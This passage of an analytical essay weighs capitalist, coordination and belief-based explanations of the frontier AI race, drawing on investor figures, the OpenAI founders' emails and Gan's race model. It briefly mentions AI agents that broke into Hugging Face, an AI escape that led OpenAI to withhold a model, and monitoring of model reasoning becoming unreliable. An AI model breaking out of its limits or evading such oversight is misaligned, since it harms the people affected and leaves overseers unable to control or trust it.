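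Timcke writes little about safety, but his argument implies that developers who depend on new funding would find it hard to pause for long. They have to keep convincing investors that growth is coming, and a new model is the most persuasive evidence they can offer. During a long pause, they would have the same expenses but no new model to show investors.

His explanation is weaker on timing. By his own account, American capital has been short of profitable outlets in manufacturing since the 1970s, so the shortage alone cannot explain why money poured into AI after 2022 and not ten years earlier. The technology, or investors' beliefs about what it could do, must also have changed. Timcke also suggested that progress was nearing a ceiling, citing the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 in August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later. And he writes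 that serving an extra user costs a developer almost nothing, but also that OpenAI loses money on each request. If the second claim is right, the industry may simply be charging too little, which is a more ordinary problem than the one his theory describes.

### How expected returns set the pace

Investors' expectations affect safety most directly by making delay expensive. In October 2023 a developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the heads of such labs typically believe AI will make money unnecessary, and seek profit largely to raise funds. But the investors who provide those funds do want profit, and they press the labs for it.

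Suppose a new model will be worth $100 billion to its investors on release, and six more months of testing would remove a small chance that it destroys the company. If the investors require a return of 20 per cent a year, $100 billion received six months late is worth only $91.3 billion to them today. Waiting costs them almost 9 per cent of the model's value, so they will want the tests only if the chance of ruin is higher than that. Investors who required only 5 per cent a year would lose 2.4 per cent by waiting, and would want the tests at any risk above that.

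The investors in this example face no rival. They hurry because of the return they require, so even a perfectly reliable pact between labs would not make them more patient. Rivals would add to the cost of waiting. Harm to other people would strengthen the case for testing, but the investors would leave it out of their calculations.

This step does not fit well with over-accumulation. Owners with more capital than they can invest well should accept modest returns, and in the example accepting modest returns leads to more testing. A defender of the account could reply that fund managers take bigger risks when safe investments pay badly, because they have promised their clients higher returns. That may be so, but over-accumulation explains why AI developers have so much money better than it explains why they cannot wait.

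### How much counts as capitalism

AI safety researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The media sociologist Nick Couldry applies the word to the economy in his Jacobin essay *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (November 2026). He starts from a blog post in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less reliable way to check what it was doing. Couldry thinks this alone was enough reason to stop. Pachocki instead proposed pacing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over their own development, and described it as "the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

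Couldry treats this reasoning as a symptom and capitalism as the disease. He defines the disease as developing extraordinarily powerful computing almost exclusively for economic ends, which he lists as "corporate profit, national economic competition, and abstract efficiency". Including national competition widens the claim considerably. Companies compete for profit within a market, but countries compete through governments, which have no shareholders and can set rules for the companies under them. If competition between countries counts as capitalism, then a state-owned laboratory racing to strengthen its country's economy would count too, and removing private owners from AI would not solve the problem.

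A wider claim is also harder to refute, because many examples that would count against the narrower one now support it. Lovely avoids this problem in *Obsolete* by treating the pressures separately. He describes four layers to the problem of controlling AI. The first two are getting machines to do what people want and wanting the right things. The third is economic, since competitors without regulation will do only as much safety work as helps them compete. The fourth is geopolitical. Fear of foreign adversaries, which he thinks politicians and companies often invoke cynically, produces a race that confirms the fear. This separation lets readers ask how much of the race would remain if American companies stopped competing for customers but the contest with China continued.

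Pachocki's remark is weak evidence for either version. A scientist may want to stay at the frontier because he is thinking of his shareholders, distrusts whoever would take his company's place there, or wants to be first.

### What the money shows

Timcke's figures for the developers come mostly from 2025, and the industry has outgrown them, as he acknowledges in his introduction. Four later reports update them. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers planned capital spending. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) cover revenue, and both rely on unnamed sources. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, September 2026) gives the valuation OpenAI hopes for.

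| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | $410 billion | about $725 billion (planned) |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $5 billion | over $65 billion |
| Anthropic's valuation | $61.5 billion | about $965 billion |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $12 billion | near $70 billion (unconfirmed) |
| OpenAI's valuation | $300 billion | about $1.4 trillion (sought) |

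Revenue growth counts against Timcke's picture of an industry that cannot sell what it makes. Anthropic's revenue has risen about thirteenfold and OpenAI's perhaps sixfold. But revenue is not profit, and together the two companies take in less than a fifth of what the four giants plan to spend this year. That comparison is rough, because not all of the spending is for AI and a data centre lasts for years, but it suggests that the builders are counting on much more growth.

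Investors are also betting on future growth. Anthropic's valuation reached $965 billion when its annual revenue was about $47 billion. If shareholders were willing to pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, the company would need to earn about $39 billion a year to justify that valuation, more than four-fifths of its revenue at the time. Anthropic has filed confidentially for a share listing, and Couldry mentions talk of a flotation at $2 trillion. A listing would let early backers sell their shares and would bring in new investors whose purchase price assumed future growth.

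These figures show that developers depend on people who expect very large returns, as the capitalist account requires, but they do not show that this expectation causes the haste. Each of the four giants may be building because the other three are, in which case all of them might welcome an agreement to build less. Investors may also be paying such prices because they believe AGI is near, and would pay much less if they stopped believing it.

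Comparing countries makes it a little easier to separate the causes. Timcke reports that private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. China concentrates more on spreading the use of AI than on building the most capable models. Chinese cities subsidise 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of training models, but the frontier has moved fastest where private capital is most plentiful, as the capitalist account would lead one to expect. However, the United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips, so Chinese developers might be behind even with as much private investment.

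### The left's quarrel over hype

Left-wing critics largely agree that profit drives the AI industry, but they disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, describes the split. On one side, the computational linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), regard talk of extinction as part of a scam. They think a language model pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them, and that people who warn it might take over the world are advertising it. The scholar Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that flatters a technology by exaggerating its power.

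This position fits easily into the capitalist account. A frightening product sounds valuable, and a company that talks about the end of the world may avoid questions about its underpaid data workers or its data centres' electricity use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Lovely that the extinction story serves to "take all the air out of the room".

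Lovely doubts that companies would choose to advertise in this way. Nearly 700 people signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but most were academics, and only one ran a publicly traded company. No Amazon or Apple employees signed, nor did any Meta executives. However, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of other top labs did sign, and a start-up seeking funding has more to gain from exaggeration than Amazon does. Altman's later statements are better evidence for Lovely. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but by November, when his company was closer to making money, he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct.

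Phillips, writing after the attack on Hugging Face, compares the sceptics to the villagers in the story of the boy who cried wolf, who have heard too many false alarms, and points out that the moral is not that there are no wolves. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders takes such warnings seriously enough to have announced a bill, with Congressman Greg Casar, that would permanently ban the development of superintelligence. Lovely and Couldry also take the danger seriously.

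The sceptics have to explain why people inside the industry act as if the danger were real. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic over it, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. Companies do not usually market a product by withholding it. The sceptics' best reply is that employees can sincerely believe a story that also suits their employer, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed careless engineering, not a machine approaching omnipotence. They can also fairly ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone, as the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson did in September.

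A profit-based account of extinction risk has to explain why owners would accept a danger that also threatens them. A factory owner who lives upwind of his chimney can profit from pollution without breathing it, but human extinction would kill the owners of AI companies too. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, relied on this reasoning when he said in a debate, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." The profit motive alone does not answer him, because the owners would not live to enjoy the profits. They may not believe the warnings, or each may think that somebody else will build the technology anyway. They may also think the gamble worthwhile for reasons that have little to do with money, such as the glory of creating a superintelligence, which Lovely himself mentions. Each of these explanations draws on the coordination account or the account based on belief. Profit and externalities are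 enough to explain smaller disasters, such as a hacked company or a botched release.

### What would count against the account

The capitalist account fails if the race would continue at the same speed without investors. The standard objection is that the Soviet Union raced the United States without private profit. A crash would be another test, and Timcke expects the boom to end in mergers, falling valuations or a wider financial crisis. If governments replaced investors as funders and the laboratories cut as many corners as before, private returns were probably not setting the pace. If the laboratories became more careful once nobody was pressing them for growth, that would strongly support the capitalist account and proposals to change who owns the laboratories.

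The capitalism account also implies that money will go first to systems that can do paid work. If developers kept passing up such systems for projects that impressed other scientists but earned little, their motive would look more like prestige.

A company's decision to hold back a model is the hardest evidence to interpret. OpenAI gave up sales by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which seems to contradict the claim that profit determines what companies do. A defender can answer that another escape would have cost OpenAI more than the delay, so caution was the profitable choice. But if both releasing and delaying a model count as evidence for the theory, nothing a company does could count against it. To avoid this, its defenders would need to say in advance how large a loss a profit-seeking company would accept for safety.

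Couldry comes close to proposing such a test when he wonders whether a company would show the same restraint on the eve of a $2 trillion stock market listing. If Anthropic withheld a model that its investors were counting on in the weeks before its listing, although no law required it to and no competitor did the same, expected returns would be a difficult explanation to defend. If it cut its tests short to release the model before the listing, the capitalist account would gain support, unless a rival had just released a better model.

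## Belief, rivalry and status as a third account

Profit cannot easily explain why an owner would risk his own death, and the race models assume, without explaining why, that rivals dread each other's victories. The third account attributes the haste to what the people in charge believe about AGI and about one another. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could take his time, and someone who expected it to spread gradually, as electricity did, would see little advantage in being first. Someone who trusted his rivals could let them win.

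Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He observes that no American car policy aims to beat China in a car race, and he suspects that some people repeat the phrase "AI race" without asking what it commits them to. He thinks transhumanists, who hope technology will let humans overcome their biological limits, have reasons to use the phrase. They want careful developers to learn how to control AI before anyone builds something deadly. Some also expect a technological singularity, in which AI compresses much future progress into a short time.

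### The emails behind OpenAI

The best first-hand evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, with whom he and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 before the two fell out. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, collects emails that the case made public and others that OpenAI (2024) published in its own defence.

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals.

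In this argument, the belief that nobody can stop AI becomes a reason to start another laboratory, which makes AI harder to stop. Profit plays little part. Altman wanted to separate the researchers' financial rewards from what they built, to reduce the conflict of interest. But he was writing to a very rich man whose backing he soon sought, so the private email may have been partly a pitch.

Musk's fear was more personal. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its winning would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. OpenAI, a charity with no shareholders and nothing to sell, was already bidding against DeepMind for staff. The day after its launch, it had raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each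 after hearing that DeepMind was about to make them counteroffers.

OpenAI's founders soon began to distrust one another too. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. They shared his worry that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk broke off the talks the same day and left OpenAI's board the following February.

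OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and chose which emails to release to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his own control. We therefore cannot judge from them how often the founders talked about money in their other conversations. But the quarrel over who should control AGI took place in private, years before OpenAI had a popular product, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity.

### Distrust without money

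Suppose two charities are building AGI and neither will ever pay a dividend. If each believes the other's founder would use AGI to rule the world, each will regard the other's success as almost as bad as a disaster. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such high enmity leaves even the leading team less room for safety, so distrust has the same effect as a large sum of money at stake would.

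Brockman argued for the opposite attitude in January 2018. He told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War slogan of people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. In the model's terms, he was recommending low enmity. In the same email he proposed to build custom chips and a massive data centre within three years, and to expand the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He evidently thought OpenAI could hurry without being reckless.

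Distrust also creates new competitors. Fear of Google helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and a split between OpenAI's leaders and Dario Amodei's group led to Anthropic. In 2023 Musk started xAI. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a safe superintelligence for that reason. If the founders had trusted one another, there might be fewer frontier developers today, and in most versions of the race model, having fewer teams reduces the danger.

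### Cowen's model of the executives

*The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a history of the race by Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, also covers these rivalries. The economist Tyler Cowen, who read a review copy, considers the competition between Amodei, Altman and Musk its major theme. According to his summary of the book in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), each of them believes that he cannot trust the others with super-powerful AI.

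Cowen concludes that people should believe these executives when they say they are acting for the good of the world. He thinks they are selfish too, but that they want power, meaning the ability to achieve their ends before the others do. Since each believes that his own company would use that power best, his selfish and altruistic motives lead to the same actions. Cowen argues that the executives sincerely worry about safety but worry even more about somebody else winning. This would explain how a person can warn that a technology may be catastrophic and then hurry to build it.

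His argument against money as the motive is weaker. He points out that all three men already have plenty, but how much is enough depends on what a person wants to do. According to OpenAI, Musk said during the 2017 negotiations that he didn't care about equity for himself and just needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Even a very rich person can need more money for an ambition like that.

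Cowen also argues that any theory of the race must explain why, despite talk of a pause, companies are still competing to invest in compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and why that competition is intensifying. The account from belief can explain the drive for compute in OpenAI's early years. In July 2017, when the laboratory had 55 employees and no commercial product, Sutskever wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought that AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

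Belief, rivalry and status explain 2026 less well. Much of the planned spending comes from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, none of which is run by Amodei, Altman or Musk. Microsoft and Amazon also rent computers to AI developers, so they can profit almost regardless of who wins. Their spending looks more like a bet on demand.

The spending also separates the three accounts less sharply than Cowen implies. An executive who wants a pause but doubts it will happen still has a reason to order computers, because he will need them if the talks fail. Data on how companies divide their computers between paying customers and research that may earn nothing for years would be more informative. An executive who cares mainly about reaching AGI first should be willing to disappoint customers to get there.

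Cowen hopes that all the leading companies, including Meta and Google, will roughly tie for first place, which would keep any one of them from dominating. But if their executives distrust each other as much as he says, a tie would combine high enmity with almost no lead, the conditions under which the race model predicts the least safety. Cowen is not alarmed, because he regards the contest as ordinary competition with much higher stakes and a lot of ego.

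Ego makes bargaining harder because two founders cannot both be the first to build AGI, whereas two companies can share a market. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017 that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and that his reasons kept changing. Musk wanted the title too, so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he said he hated the job. But a chief executive also has power over the company, so wanting the title does not prove that either man cared mainly about status.

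### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, both critics of the industry, look further back for the source of these beliefs. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI research. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings, while extropians and cosmists want new kinds of minds to spread through space. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists try to improve their reasoning and decisions. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

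Gebru and Torres argue that the race to AGI grew out of the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres's reference entry *TESCREAL* dates the movement to the early 1990s and describes it as enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. According to a commenter on the LessWrong email archive, Musk and Altman had both read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and met him that year.

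In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao describes how one of these beliefs helped to divide OpenAI. Effective altruists weigh a possible disaster by multiplying how bad it would be by how likely it is, so even an improbable extinction can matter enormously if it would also destroy everything future generations might have had. Hao connects this reasoning with the idea of AI safety that OpenAI had held from its beginning. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did, and this disagreement played a critical part in their split from OpenAI.

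Ozy Brennan attacks the TESCREAL label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* but concedes one strength, that it identifies assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will have deaths on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will become strange very quickly and that AI will do much to shape it. An outsider can easily miss these assumptions, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would need someone to explain liberal democracy.

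Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to colonise space or become posthuman. Brennan also thinks the practical disagreement between Torres and longtermists is mostly factual. People who think AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it whether or not they care about trillions of future people, and people who don't think so will worry more about climate change.

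The bundle is a poor explanation of the race because it can include both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, and Andreessen, who thinks stopping it would be murder. Belonging to it therefore does not tell us who will race. The eugenic ancestry of an idea also does not show why a person holds it today. The founders of OpenAI had the further conviction that somebody would build AGI regardless and that a particular competitor must not be the one to do it. The critics are more convincing about why a small group of people considered AGI worth building before it could earn money.

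### How talk can start a race

Beliefs about a race can also help cause it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were early to distinguish the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or increase the risk of conflict. The rhetoric already had some basis then, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitious goals for AI.

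Talk is most dangerous when each side would be careful if it expected the other to be. The lab in the earlier example does better by being careful only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will be careful too. If speeches about an "AI war" reduce its confidence from 85 per cent to 75, it will go fast, and its rival will then have reason to do the same, although neither had planned to race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference.

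The process is slower between countries. American politicians who believe China is racing may relax their own rules and restrict what China can buy. Chinese officials may take this as proof of hostility and speed up too. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) offers some evidence for these steps. The American government opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article is not an independent check on his earlier warning.

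There is little evidence that China has responded by racing towards AGI. Its national AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan it published in March 2026 commits the state only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one national effort. Some Chinese executives, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but the state's plans remain cautious after nine years of American warnings about a Chinese race. So far, talk of a race has changed American policy more clearly than Chinese policy.

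### Who sold the race to Washington

The American story began in 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began using the plan in arguments about other issues, as Transformer has reported.

| Year | Who made the claim | What they claimed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, to US intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
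| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | The US would fall behind Chinese competitors | Lighter rules on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | A Californian bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests before release |
| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments on the AI Action Plan | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI | Faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules |

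People with sincere fears lobbied as well. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips the following year. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind them, had studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, which also published *Racing to the precipice*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the think tanks that shaped the administration's views. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds Transformer, as the article discloses.

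### Telling belief from lobbying

According to Palladium, defence contractors and their investors want profit, but the heads of AI laboratories act from genuine conviction, and their early writings treat AI as a winner-take-all game. Those writings may also attract money, however, and companies can define AGI in financial terms. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

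One sign of lobbying is a stated belief that changes with the speaker's business interests. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government, and two years later he was warning senators about Chinese competition. He might have changed his mind, but the new view also suited his business. Attitudes to export controls are harder to read because each position suits the company that holds it. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, supports the controls and says that China must not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls them misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology.

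A more revealing test is whether a company accepts the sacrifices that its belief implies. An executive who truly thought that a dictatorship was about to gain decisive power should welcome strict security rules and government inspection, even if they delayed his products. If he mentions the danger only when asking for subsidies, permits and weaker rules, he is probably using it as a sales argument. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every policy proposal, including the one on copyright, though it is hard to see why the danger from China would settle that question.

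Talk of a race has also continued without the belief that supposedly drives it. Biden's officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, yet the administration still described a race, with the goal changed to the worldwide use of American technology. Either officials had other reasons to want a race, such as trade and military power, or the companies around them did.

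Leopold Aschenbrenner is a harder case. After leaving OpenAI he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that warned that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computers and power. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. These investments suggest that he believes his forecast, but he also earns more if others believe it.

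The most useful comparison would be between what companies tell governments and what their leaders tell each other, and the emails allow a small one. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news report about China's AI plan and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought it might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project. They were worried enough about China to discuss it in private, but their worry was that it would steal OpenAI's work. Altman, who was not on that exchange, told intelligence officials the same year that China already had an AGI project of its own. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

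## Whether the accounts differ in substance or in words

Some critics think that people who blame Moloch are describing capitalism and avoiding its name. The sociologist Mark Carrigan made this charge against Max Tegmark in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse…* (2023). Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who had signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, explained the race on Lex Fridman's podcast by saying that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it". Carrigan noticed that he used neither political economy nor ordinary economics to explain why companies compete. Tegmark seemed to mean capitalist competition at some points and a real force that excused the people involved at others.

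The second reading is doubtful. FinTech Futures' *Breaking Moloch* quotes Tegmark calling Moloch a "game theory monster" in the same interview, which sounds like a metaphor for bad incentives. Still, the metaphor obscures who made the decisions, because the "us" whom Moloch tricks includes both the chief executives who decided to build AGI and billions of people who had no say. Replacing "Moloch" with "capitalism" would not by itself make the executives' role clearer, since Marx also thought that competition drives owners whatever their character.

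People who talk about Moloch don't generally refuse to talk about capitalism, either. Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of a project on global catastrophic risks, discusses both at length with the broadcaster Liv Boeree in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, which has chapters called "Capitalism & Moloch" and "Bad People or Bad System?" Alexander's essay, published nine years before Carrigan's complaint, lists capitalism as the fifth of its fourteen examples.

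### What Alexander says about capitalism

Alexander imagines a sweatshop owner in a cutthroat industry who might like to pay his workers more. To do so he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would drive him out of business. Many of those rivals may feel the same way, but none dares to raise wages without a firm guarantee that the others will too. Alexander says he knows very little about Marx, but he thinks Marx understood this well and that summing up his theory as "capitalists are greedy" does him a disservice.

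His other examples show why he thinks capitalism is a big part of Moloch but not the same thing. Rats on a crowded island give up art because the rats that only look for food leave more descendants. Cancer cells crowd out the cells that cooperate. Farming peoples displaced foragers who may have lived better, and countries buy missiles because their neighbours might otherwise attack them. None of these cases requires wages or private owners. In his essay, capitalism also protects people from Moloch, as long as companies have to please customers and attract workers.

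A Marxist could reply that capitalism involves class, which Moloch leaves out. In most of Alexander's traps the competitors start as equals, such as a thousand farmers with identical fish farms. Marx's mill has an owner and workers who have to sell their labour because they own nothing else. Moloch, in turn, covers arms races, which capitalism leaves out. The contest between AI companies fits both accounts, which helps explain why each side suspects the other of renaming its idea.

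People in the rationalist community have also made fun of the habit. In the dialogue *Meditations on Mot*, a man starts to reveal which ancient god is responsible for almost all our suffering, and his friend interrupts to guess Moloch. The joke is fair because a name that fits cancer, Congress and AI equally well is little help in choosing a remedy for any of them.

### Translating one account into the other

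To predict how fast an AI race will go, an economist building a race model has to decide who the players are, what the winner gets and how much each player fears a rival's victory. Much of the left's account is about what determines those inputs. On this account, the players are the few companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars. The prize is huge because a company is allowed to own an AI system outright and sell its work in place of people's. A company fears a rival's victory because its investors could lose their money.

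In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, and that single enmity figure can combine two explanations of the danger. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and its enmity is 0.6, half from fear of losing money and half from fear that the rival would abuse its power. The leader chooses a safety level of one-third, and the risk of disaster is 67 per cent. Removing either fear would halve the risk, but a different form of ownership might remove only the fear of losing money.

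The table takes some sentences from each account, puts them in the other side's terms and asks whether they remain true.

| Original sentence | In the other side's terms | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| *Coordination:* A lab that slows down alone loses its place. | A firm that stops accumulating loses its market. | Yes, unchanged |
| *Coordination:* Every lab would slow down if the others did. | Owners would accept slower growth if all other owners did. | Only if they hurry from fear of rivals, and not because they want quick returns |
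| *Coordination:* Nobody wants this race. | Owners and workers both lose by it. | No, since the left thinks some owners gain |
| *Capitalism:* Owners keep the gains while others bear most of the harm. | The race has large externalities. | Yes, unchanged |
| *Capitalism:* Companies race because AI could replace paid labour. | The prize is large because AI could replace paid labour. | Yes, but race models do not explain the size of the prize |
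| *Capitalism:* Only labour creates surplus value. | (No equivalent) | No, but the rest of the account can do without it |
| *Capitalism:* Public ownership would end the race. | Public ownership would remove the prize or the enmity. | Only if public owners have no rivals they fear |

### Gan's model of a prize and a shared danger

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) quantifies much of this translation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides AI companies' haste into the part caused by competition for a commercial prize and the part caused by each company bearing only some of the danger.

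Three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computers to use for making its models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slow lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also stays there longer.

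A disaster at any of the three labs would wipe out the value of all three. If there is no disaster, one lab wins the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three are level.

When the labs race, each spends half its computers on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of disaster. Under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined value, only 0.06 per cent of the computers would go to capability research, which is almost a halt. The labs would finish in 69 months, with a 6 per cent risk of disaster.

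Both forces make a lab less willing to wait. Gan assumes that labs discount future gains by 3 per cent a year, so if all three finish a month later, they lose 0.25 per cent of their value. A lab that delays alone loses another 2.5 per cent because it falls behind in the contest. It also counts only a third of the danger it creates, because it ignores the harm a disaster would do to the other two. It will therefore wait another month only if waiting removes at least 8.25 percentage points of hazard (the monthly risks added together), which is three times its 2.75 per cent loss. Gan calls this requirement the lab's hurdle. Under the common rule the hurdle is only 0.25 points.

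Removing one force at a time gives four cases:

| | Each lab counts a third of the danger it creates | Each lab counts all the danger it creates |
|---|---|---|
| **Being early helps to win the prize** | 50% of computers on research, 75% risk | 3.1% on research, 33% risk |
| **The prize goes by lottery** | 0.33% on research, 12% risk | 0.06% on research, 6% risk |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the labs first start to count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then supplies only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. The two forces multiply each other, and neither alone would make the labs spend more than a few per cent of their computers on research.

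Gan repeats the calculation for a race that carries a 25 per cent risk. Removing the contest first achieves 69 per cent of the reduction, but the contest's average share over the two orders is 44 per cent, so the danger that labs ignore matters more. When the risk is about 12 per cent, the contest accounts for none of it, because impatience and ignored danger alone would make labs move at the assumed speed.

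Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though a general estimate like this should be lower than the risk in a rapid takeoff. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the more reason they have to blame the race, since a lab would need a powerful motive to accept such a risk.

### Open source, restraint and the White House Accord

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead. Each discovery would also speed up all three labs, so the lab that made it would have to take all of the added danger into account. In Gan's model, such labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule. He accepts that in practice releases often come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. He also assumes that the prize is as large as before and that one lab still wins it, which seems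 unlikely if anyone can copy the product.

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than the common rule does. If a single lab cuts the share of its computers used for research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If the lab cuts its share to 10 per cent, its rivals barely respond and the risk is 68 per cent. In the model, a company is therefore wrong to say that its restraint would make no difference, and also wrong to expect the others to follow its example.

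The number of labs matters as well. Two labs would take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent risk, while four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81 per cent risk.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so he expects it to leave the race as it is. If the audits led every lab to use 25 per cent of its computers for safety research, the risk would fall only to 54 per cent, because the labs would use the rest for capability research. With a common rule on speed as well, the risk would fall to 4 per cent.

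### What the numbers can't settle

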